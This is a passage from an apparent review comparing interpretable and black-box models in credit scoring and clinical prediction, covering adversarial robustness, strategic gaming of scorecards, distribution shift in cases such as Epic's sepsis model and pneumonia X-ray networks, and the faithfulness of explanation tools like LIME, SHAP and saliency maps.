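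The likely reason is that the attacks changed only defaulters' records. When the researchers attacked the original models with either gradient method or with DeepFool, the share of repaid loans that each model classified correctly stayed the same to three decimal places. The test included no altered records of people who would repay, so any sign of alteration identified a defaulter. The researchers acknowledge that the retrained models learned to recognise a shift of fixed size. Lenders could not rely on this clue, because people who repay also round up their incomes, and a model trained this way might refuse them for it.

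The logistic regression results have a second problem. After training on the one-step attack, the model flagged 71.0% of defaulters on unaltered data and 86.8% on attacked data. The share should have fallen, because logistic regression scores applicants with a weighted sum, and an attack aimed at that sum can only make a defaulter look safer. Unless the attack code contained an error, the altered records must have been designed to fool a different model, most likely the original one. The high figures are therefore weak evidence that the retrained model would withstand an applicant or fraudster who probes it directly.

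Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of attacks, because a model trained on gradient attacks gained almost no protection against random corruption. That part of their advice is sensible, since a lender rarely knows how people will cheat. It is uncertain how much protection the mixture gives, for the same two reasons.

### A suspiciously good starting point

An AUC of 0.90 on unaltered Lending Club data is also surprising. The same models reached only about 0.70 on Prosper, and *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* concluded from its own results that Lending Club defaults are hard to predict with the features available. The usual explanation for such a high score is leakage, meaning that the model was trained on information that isn't available when someone applies. The full Lending Club file has 141 variables, some recorded after the loan was issued, and *The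 Challenger* (2025) excludes those before training its models. A model that uses the amount a borrower has already repaid will appear very accurate but be useless for assessing new applications.

That explanation does not fit this case. *LendingClub notebook*, a worked exercise in predicting default, appears to use the same file, since the number of loans and the counts of missing values match. The notebook lists every feature, and none is a record of repayments.

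The addresses are a more likely cause. According to the notebook's list of features, Lending Club recorded only the first three digits of a ZIP code, but the file contains full addresses with five-digit codes. One of these codes, 05113, appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia. The number of columns in the notebook's final table implies that nearly 400,000 borrowers share ten ZIP codes. Someone evidently invented the addresses, perhaps to give students an extra column to process, and may have assigned the codes based partly on whether the loan was repaid.

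The random corruption test supports this suspicion. Swapping ZIP codes and other values at random lowered the AUC by about 0.04 on Lending Club, but by only 0.002 to 0.008 on Prosper, where the corresponding feature was the borrower's state. One would expect this difference if the Lending Club ZIP codes carried much of the information about the outcome, but it isn't proof. Retraining the models without the codes would show whether they did. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), which uses about 396,000 Lending Club loans, removed the address column before training.

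The invented codes would also distort the robustness comparison. The gradient attacks shift values by fractions, and the paper reports that they never produced a fractional category, so they apparently did not change the ZIP code. If so, all three models kept their most predictive input during those attacks and appeared more robust than they would with a real applicant. That would make the Prosper results the better guide despite the smaller sample, and they favour the logistic regression.

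### Tabular foundation models

Neural networks developed for tables differ greatly. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, alongside tree models and five ordinary neural networks. Their data included records of intensive-care patients and a different version of the Lending Club loans. Their attack combined gradients with a slower search and was constrained by rules for valid records, such as that a salary cannot be negative.

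The percentages below are each model's sensitivity before and after the attack.

| Model | Loans, before | Loans, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5% | 0.3% | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 49.3% | 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 80.4% | 35.7% |
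| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 70.7% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% |

The foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost. Doubling the limit on the attack made little further difference to their results on the loan data. Djilani and colleagues partly reduced this weakness in one model by adding altered examples to the past records it uses when making predictions. This raised the share of loan cases it identified under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%.

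STG and TabNet performed almost equally well on unaltered loan data, but only STG withstood the attack. Its training switches off unnecessary features, which may be why it was so robust, since an attacker gains nothing by changing a feature the model ignores. The experiment did not test this explanation.

These results don't show whether readable models are harder to fool, because the comparison includes no logistic regression, scorecard or single tree. Sensitivity is also an incomplete measure, because a model that labelled everyone positive would score 100% before and after any attack. But the gap between STG and TabNet shows that "deep network" is too broad a category for predicting robustness.

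### Readable steps inside a deep network

An attacker can alter an image to mislead the deep layers of an interpretable model, and the readable last step then passes on their errors. In the mammogram model described earlier, the last step gives a weight of −16 to the score for a sharp margin and +6 to the score for a spiculated one. If an altered image lowered the first score by 0.1 and raised the second by 0.1, the weighted sum would rise by 2.2, which on a log-odds scale would multiply the odds of cancer by nine. A radiologist could follow the calculation correctly and still reach the wrong answer, unless she noticed that the edge of the mass did not look spiculated.

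Some evidence nevertheless suggests that readable intermediate findings make a network harder to fool. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, studied networks that predict the emotion in a piece of film music. Their readable model, a concept bottleneck, first rates seven qualities that musicians have names for, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then computes eight emotion ratings as weighted sums of the seven. The attack made tiny changes to the input to push the predicted emotions as far as possible from listeners' ratings.

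The readable bottleneck model was substantially more robust than an ordinary black box and about as robust as black boxes that had gone through adversarial training, which takes more computation. Hoedt and colleagues suspected that the shape of the network might explain the difference, so they also trained a control network with the same seven-unit bottleneck but didn't teach it the seven named qualities. However, the control network learned only from the 360 film excerpts, while the readable model also learned from 5,000 music clips rated for the seven qualities. The extra data may have made the readable model more robust, whether or not the named qualities mattered.

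Results from music may not carry over to medicine either. Crafted noise could distort the comparisons made by ProtoPNet, the prototype network described earlier. A hospital has to test its own interpretable network on deliberately altered inputs to find out whether it resists tampering.

### Does publishing the rule invite gaming?

Applicants can see from a published scorecard exactly which changes would improve their scores. Researchers call this problem strategic classification and treat it as a two-move game in which the lender announces a rule and each applicant then decides whether changing her features is worth the effort.

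Suppose the bank's cut-off is 560 and any applicant can gain up to 15 points through easy manoeuvres, such as moving a card balance to a relative for a month. Everyone whose original score, before any manoeuvres, is at least 545 can now get a loan. If the bank anticipates this and raises the cut-off to 575, it again lends only to people whose original score is at least 560, but those below 575 have to use the manoeuvres to qualify. An applicant with an original score of 565 who does nothing is refused, while one with 562 who moves a balance to a relative can get the loan. In practice, people with savings or a good adviser can gain more points than others, so the higher cut-off most disadvantages those who have neither.

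Secrecy limits this kind of gaming, but it doesn't reliably stop a determined attacker. Djilani and colleagues tested changes developed against one model on other models. On the loan data, changes aimed at the VIME network reduced the share of cases that TabPFNv2 identified from about 60% to 9.9%, which is close to the effect of a direct attack. Changes transferred less well between other pairs of models. Those aimed at TabPFNv2, for example, reduced XGBoost's share from 67.9% to 32.7%, whereas a direct attack reduced it to 10.3%. An attacker needs past loan records to build a stand-in model, so this threat comes more from organised fraudsters than from ordinary applicants. Secrecy therefore hides the rule more effectively from honest applicants than from fraudsters.

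A simple model can resist gaming if it relies on facts that are hard to fake. The invented scorecard gives up to 26 points for low credit use, which an applicant can arrange for a single month, and up to 35 points for having no late payments, which takes two years of paying on time. Someone who pays on time for two years to gain the points has become a better borrower, as Rudin argued. The lender could make credit use just as hard to game by averaging it over the past year. The new SCHUFA score partly follows this principle, since an applicant cannot earn the 264 points for a clean record by rewording an application. With a readable table of points, the lender can also see how many points it gives for each easily faked fact.

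Facts that are hard to fake can also be hard for honest people to acquire. A recent immigrant cannot produce ten years of credit history, however reliable she is. A lender that drops every feature that applicants can manipulate may therefore refuse good borrowers whose only evidence that they can repay is their current income.

Verification avoids some of this harm. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend checking influential features against outside sources, and with a simple model the lender can work out whom to check. If the cut-off is 560 and overstating income by 20% could add at most 12 points to anyone's score, an applicant who scores 572 or more would pass even with her true income. The lender then needs pay slips only from applicants who score between 560 and 571.

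## Which models hold up when data are noisy or come from somewhere new?

Simple models do not reliably hold up better than complex ones when the data change. In the few studies that compare them directly, some simple models lost more accuracy than complex ones and others lost less. Many of the larger studies leave out readable models. Readability does let people find some of a model's faults before they use it, but other faults appear only in tests on data from elsewhere.

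### How the data can change

Some applicants overstate their income on purpose, but most bad inputs are accidents. Sometimes every input is correct, but conditions have changed since the model was trained.

| Change | In a hospital | At a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | A nurse enters a weight of 70 kg as 700 | A clerk enters a monthly income of $4,000 as $40,000 |
| Missing value | The laboratory has not returned a blood count | The credit bureau has no file on a recent immigrant |
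| New population | Doctors use a model built on outpatients in intensive care | A bank that used to lend to homeowners starts lending to students |
| New equipment | A new scanner produces brighter images | A new online form asks for yearly income, not monthly |
| New link between features and outcome | A new drug makes a dangerous infection easy to treat | A payment holiday keeps missed payments off credit files |

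The last three rows are distribution shifts, which researchers classify by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when more students apply. In a label shift, the share of positive cases changes. In a concept shift, the risk associated with the same inputs changes. For example, a clean credit file may be weaker evidence of low risk after a payment holiday. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that real shifts are nearly always a mixture of the three in unknown proportions.

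Random errors did little harm overall to any model in the Prosper loan experiment, but a single typing error can badly distort one applicant's score. The size of the distortion depends on how the model treats extreme values. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.1 to the log-odds of repayment for every $1,000 of monthly income. Typing $40,000 instead of $4,000 then adds 3.6, which multiplies the estimated odds of repayment by 37. A scorecard that puts everyone above $8,000 in a single range might add only 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Trees, including boosted trees, limit the damage in the same way, because their output stays constant beyond the last cut-off. But the limit also applies to correct values. After years of inflation, ordinary incomes move into the scorecard's top range, and more and more applicants get full points for income.

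Missing values can leave a model without a usable score. Epic warns that the scores of its second sepsis model vary too much in the first hour if the patient's blood count has not arrived. A 2026 study of that model by Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan and 10% at Emory. At the study's threshold, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

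### Comparisons on tabular data

Billa and colleagues tested their readable models on shifted data as well as on ordinary test data. For 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, they sorted the records by outcome and divided them into quarters. They trained each model on three quarters and tested it on the fourth, so the model had to predict values outside those it had learned from.

Ordinary linear regression and decision trees fell in the ranking under this test, while LASSO, generalised linear models and k-nearest neighbours rose. LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak weights to zero, a generalised linear model passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve, and k-nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar past records. Billa and colleagues describe LASSO and the generalised linear models as penalised, which may explain why they did better than plain regression.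 The results are average ranks, so they show which models gained places but not how much accuracy each lost.

Screening usually predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and the results for such outcomes were less clear. For 79 data sets of this kind, the researchers changed the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two. The models' results became more variable, and the differences between models shrank. Logistic regression held up relatively well on data with many features. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which had risen in the rankings when the outcome was a number, did markedly worse on small data sets and on those with many features.

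Changing the share of positive cases is also a limited test, because Billa and colleagues measured performance by F1, which can change with that share even when a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are true cases. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 0.59 when 10% of people are positive cases and 0.73 when 20% are. The researchers also deleted every record with a missing value, so they did not test which models work best with missing data.

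TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 yes-or-no tasks, each with a training group and a test group of real people that differ in a known way. The table shows how much accuracy well-tuned boosted trees lost on five of these tasks.

| Task | The groups differ in | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Dying in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
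| Developing sepsis | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Returning to hospital with diabetes | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Having diabetes | Race | 4.5 |

Gardner and colleagues chose tasks on which strong models did significantly worse on the new group, so these losses are not typical of all shifts. Across the 19 methods they compared, models that were more accurate on the familiar group were usually more accurate on the new one too (a correlation of 0.81). Accuracy on the familiar group and the change in the share of positive cases together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. Methods designed to withstand shifts could narrow the gap between the groups, but they were less accurate on the familiar one. The 19 methods include boosted trees and many neural networks but no logistic regression, scorecard or additive model.

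Newer benchmarks have the same omission. *TabFSBench* (2025), which deals with changes in the available features, draws its models from boosted trees, deep networks, language models and language models adapted to tables. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) ran nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks. AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the new groups, and models that did better on familiar data again tended to do better on unfamiliar data. Loza and colleagues conclude that foundation models have no inherent advantage under shift.

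Their smaller gaps mean little because the familiar test group for the home-equity loans had 278 applicants, which gives each AUC a standard error of at least 0.03. The paper states that every model did worse on the new groups, but some models in its comparison of training methods did slightly better.

The home-equity task does show how much the choice of measure matters. Boosted trees lost 22.6 points of accuracy on it, while no foundation model's AUC fell by more than 0.06. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison is loose, but a change in the default rate would produce this pattern. It can make a fixed threshold badly wrong while leaving the ranking of applicants almost intact. If nothing else has changed, a lender can correct the predicted risks with one addition:

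new ln(odds of default) = old ln(odds of default) + ln(new average odds / old average odds)

If the default rate rises from 5% to 10%, the average odds of default rise from 0.053 to 0.111, and an applicant with a predicted risk of 20% now has a risk of about 35%. The lender corrects for this on a scorecard by changing the starting value. It can apply the same correction to the output of a deep network, so the readable model has no advantage here.

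*A Machine-Learning Approach for Dynamic Prediction of Sepsis-Induced Coagulopathy* compares simple and complex models that predict a blood-clotting disorder in patients with sepsis. The researchers developed the models on one intensive-care database and tested them on another.

| Model | AUC, original database | AUC, outside database |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine-learning model | 0.869 | 0.842 |
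| Compact machine-learning model | 0.854 | 0.803 |
| Logistic regression | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| Clinical point score | 0.709 | 0.752 |

On the outside data, the logistic regression lost the most accuracy, while the point score, which is even simpler, improved. One possible reason is that the researchers fitted the regression to the original database but used the point score unchanged, so the score wasn't tuned to patterns specific to that database. The full model was still the most accurate. A hospital that chose the model with the smallest drop would have picked the point score and missed more cases, since its sensitivity was 65.5%, compared with 80.0% for the full model. The point score raised fewer false alarms at those thresholds, however.

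### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how a neural network can use the hospital as a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label but is unrelated to the disease. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

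| Training images | AUC, new images from the same source | AUC, the other training hospital | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues tested a network trained on data from both hospitals, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the networks trained at one hospital. It appeared much better when they tested it on both hospitals' data together, with an AUC of 0.931.

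The difference arises because the AUC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, that a model ranks correctly. In the combined test set, about 73% of pairs match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a patient without pneumonia from the NIH. A model that recognises only the hospital ranks all of these correctly. It also ranks half of the 25% of pairs from the same hospital correctly by chance, and it gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, without any information about the patients' lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a model of this kind.

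They then tested whether differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals cause networks to rely on which hospital a patient came from. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
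|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it did better on images from the training hospitals and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but all four networks trained with unequal rates did worse there than the one trained with equal rates.

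Neural networks can easily identify where an X-ray came from. One trained by Zech and colleagues correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards without a mistake. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so even within one hospital a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting the disease.

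An additive model could use the same difference if its data included a column for the hospital, but its developer would see a large effect for Mount Sinai in the graphs and could delete it. In the X-ray network, by contrast, the information was spread over the image and nearly seven million weights. An interpretable last step may not solve this problem. On retinal photographs, the sparse BagNet and the black-box ResNet-50 had almost the same average AUC over ten outside data sets.

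Testing at other hospitals does not expose every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and these tubes often appear in the NIH images labelled "collapsed lung". A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Treatment also explains why the pneumonia models gave asthmatic patients a low risk.

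### Equal scores, different models

Suppose that at one hospital 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients have a cloudy patch on their X-ray. Staff there also use a portable scanner for 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others. A model that detects the patch and a model that detects signs of the scanner both have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At another hospital, staff use the portable scanner for half of all patients, whatever their illness. The patch model works as before, but the scanner model does no better than chance.

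The first hospital's test scores cannot show which model is better. This problem is called underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score do not determine which of several models is right. With a neural network, the outcome can depend on chance factors such as its random starting weights. The models in a Rashomon set have nearly equal errors on one dataset but may not on another.

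The same thing can happen to a lender with a scorecard. If most of its online applicants were once young people with little savings, a card that deducts points for applying online may predict default as well as one that deducts points for low savings. When the lender closes its branches, everyone applies online, and the card that penalizes online applications deducts points from everybody. The readable form helps here because a reviewer can see "applied online" in the table and ask why it should matter.

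Readers who can see a term in a model can't always tell whether it belongs there. The two explainable boosting machines that learned different effects for race had almost the same error on the Florida data. Their predictions could diverge in a county where race was less closely related to the other features, and neither model's graph shows by how much.

To check for underspecification without waiting for new outcomes, a developer can train several models with about the same test score, run them all on recent records and look for people on whom they disagree. Disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the predictions for those people. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data did, since all the models may use the same shortcut.

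### The Epic sepsis model

Even a simple model can perform poorly at a new hospital, as Epic's first sepsis model, the penalised logistic regression described earlier, did at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 7% of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of the stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

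Part of this gap comes from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to show when the illness began. A model can therefore appear to fail at a new hospital partly because the hospital measures a different outcome.

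The model also used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues (2026) list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate in old records but give the doctor little new information. If Epic had published the formula, outsiders could have questioned that input before hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

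Results at other hospitals differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the heterogeneity index for the model was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between hospitals. The pooled AUC of 0.65 is therefore a poor guide to what any single hospital should expect.

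The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which uses boosted trees, did better than the first, but all four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned it beforehand, so the study doesn't show how well it would work at a new hospital without tuning. Even after tuning, the AUC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two purely specialist referral centres, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the other two sites. The referral centres had more sepsis that began during a hospital stay, which is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

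### What reading can find and what needs testing

Reading a model can expose a term that makes no sense, such as points for applying online. It can also expose a mistyped input. A loan officer who sees full points for income on a part-time cleaner's scorecard has a reason to check the form. Software can catch the crudest errors, such as a weight of 700 kg, for any type of model. The scorecard helps more with catching values that are possible in general but unlikely for the person being screened, provided that someone looks at it.

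To find out whether the points in a scoring table are still justified, a lender has to compare the table's predictions with what borrowers did. Reading the table is not enough, because one that gives 35 points for no late payments looks the same before and after a payment holiday.

Those results arrive late, since a lender may wait two years to see who defaults, but it can monitor the inputs and scores from the first day. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share at the time of training:

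index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the shares in three bands change from 20%, 60% and 20% to 30%, 55% and 15%, the population stability index is 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a small change. The index works equally well for a scorecard and a deep network. It does not detect concept shift, so it stays at zero if the same kinds of people keep applying but more of them default.

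Hospitals learn outcomes sooner, but a model's alerts can affect the records hospitals use to check the model. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as a case only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore make its own prediction appear correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's introduction, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

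Outside tests also need enough cases. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia patients, so the pooled network's AUC of 0.815 there had a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, and its true performance could have been mediocre or good. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital needs about 10,000 X-rays to obtain 100 cases. A small hospital can combine its results with those of similar hospitals, but this may hide a problem that affects only its own scanner.

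## Do explanation tools report what a deep network actually did?

Explanation tools show part of what a deep network did, and users usually can't tell what is missing. Some tools produce much the same explanation after researchers have randomized the network's weights, and different tools often explain the same output differently. These tools are most useful to developers who already suspect a particular fault.

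A scorecard lists its features in a table, where a reviewer can see and question an entry such as "applied online". A deep network has no such table, so explanation tools reconstruct how it reached an output by changing the inputs or measuring how the output responds to them. Most of these tools produce a feature attribution, which assigns each feature or pixel a share of the output.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. For a refused loan applicant, it works roughly as follows:

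1. LIME makes many copies of her record and randomly changes some values in each.
2. The black box scores every copy.
3. LIME fits a short weighted sum to these scores, giving more importance to copies that are close to her real record.
4. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

LIME's result depends on how close the copies are to the applicant. Suppose a model treats everyone who uses between 50% and 70% of their credit limit alike, and the applicant uses 60%. LIME gives credit use a weight of zero if the copies range from 52% to 68%, but may give it a large weight if they range from 0% to 100%. Both weights are right for the range they cover, but an applicant who is told that credit use has no effect could wrongly conclude that paying down her card is pointless.

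### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they assign each feature a share of the difference between a person's score and a baseline.

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a risk of 0.1 with neither fever nor low blood pressure, 0.3 with fever alone, 0.2 with low blood pressure alone and 0.8 with both. The Shapley calculation adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the risk.

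| Order | Fever adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Low blood pressure first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Fever alone adds only 0.2 and low blood pressure alone only 0.1. The remaining 0.4 appears only when the patient has both. The method splits it equally between the two shares, so a reader can't tell from them that it depends on the combination.

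A second model might give a risk of 0.5 for fever alone and 0.4 for low blood pressure alone, and match the first model when the patient has neither or both. Its shares would also be 0.4 and 0.3, although its effects just add up. If the fever disappeared, the risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in the second model and to 0.2 in the first. A doctor who saw only the shares could not tell the models apart. An additive model with a term for the pair would show the difference.

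SHAP is the best-known tool for computing such shares. It usually approximates them, because 20 features have over a million combinations. Most models can't score a record with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records, and the shares depend on whose records it uses. The invented scorecard had the same problem, since the feature that lost the applicant the most points changed with the comparison.

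*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2018 assessment of both tools, points out that LIME gives users a small model in which they can change an input and see how the prediction changes, while SHAP returns only each input's share of the prediction. But LIME's model approximates the network and is reliable only near the original case.

### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest version plots the gradient, or slope, at each pixel.

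A slope can miss the evidence that produced the output. Suppose a network's score equals the amount of evidence in an image, up to a maximum of 1. An image with an evidence value of 2 scores 1, but the slope there is zero because slightly more or less evidence would not change the score. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the slope along a path from a blank image to the real one. The average here is 0.5, and multiplying it by the evidence value of 2 recovers the full score of 1.

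SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation, the post-hoc method in the retinal study, discards negative values as it traces the output back through the layers, which gives sharper maps.

Grad-CAM uses the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a set of coarse grids that each respond to a different pattern. It weights each grid by the average slope of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is blurry, but unlike a plain edge drawing, it relates to a particular diagnosis.

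### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For the invented applicant with 545 points, the explanation could be "You would have got the loan if you had used less than 30% of your credit limit." With a black box, a program has to search for such a change, but anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the altered record through it.

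That makes a counterfactual more reliable than an attribution, within narrow limits. It accurately describes the model's decisions on two records, hers and the altered one, but does not show how the model treats records in between. Many other changes might also reverse the decision, and the reason she is given depends on which change the program selects.

The smallest change to an image that switches a network's output from "diseased" to "healthy" is often a set of pixel changes too small to see. This kind of counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example, and a doctor can learn nothing about the disease from it.

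### Sanity checks

An explanation is faithful if it identifies everything that substantially influenced the output and nothing else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives this definition for image regions. An explanation is stable if nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs get nearly identical explanations. A plausible explanation may be neither faithful nor stable. For example, if a network diagnosed cancer from a hospital's tag in the corner of a scan, a heatmap centred on the tumour would be plausible but unfaithful.

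Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two minimal tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output layer down. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If a saliency map stays the same in either test, it can't show much about what the original network learned.

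The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two failed methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in its map, but the pattern of positive and negative values bore almost no resemblance to the original. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so some of the picture remains in the map whatever the network computes.

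In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network could both produce the correct map. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one.

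Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned, but a hospital would still have to check that the method does so on the hospital's own scans. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity checks may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones. Their reply also weakens the objection to the retinal study's use of guided backpropagation as its comparison, though another post-hoc method might have found more of the lesions.

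### Hiding parts of the image

In a more demanding test, researchers hide the regions that a map ranks highest and measure how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when they hide random regions.

Poolpol and colleagues applied this test to a network that classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They found that the result depended on how they hid a region. The table gives the network's average confidence as regions were hidden, so lower values are better.

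| Order of hiding | Region filled with black | Region removed from the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the hidden regions of a scan were filled with black, HiResCAM appeared no better than a random order at choosing which regions to hide, probably because black patches look so unlike a real scan that they disrupt the network wherever they are. HiResCAM clearly beat the random order when the network was made to ignore the hidden regions instead. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the methods may rank differently on a more accurate one, but black filling is likely to cause the same problem in other networks.

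In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Developers often use a heatmap to display such a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each part of the image. The researchers hid small patches of each chest X-ray one at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlation between attention and these shifts was between −0.17 and −0.05 on one data set and about +0.06 on a second, so attention was almost no help in identifying which regions mattered.

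Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. It barely used the X-ray, even though a heatmap over an X-ray suggests that the model did use it.

Two ordinary networks trained on chest X-rays served as controls. Their Grad-CAM maps overlapped with radiologists' markings more than shuffled maps did, which shows that the overlap measure can detect a match. The study reports correlations with hidden patches only for the vision-language models, so it does not show how faithful the Grad-CAM maps were.

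### Disagreement and instability

Few users have time for such experiments, and many compare several tools instead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which two explanations disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

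The researchers then compared six tools on several data sets, including the records of the 1,000 German credit applicants. On records of US defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple people. The tools generally disagreed more on the credit data, which have 20 features, than on the defendant data, which have seven. Their disagreement over a neural network was similar to or stronger than their disagreement over a logistic regression.

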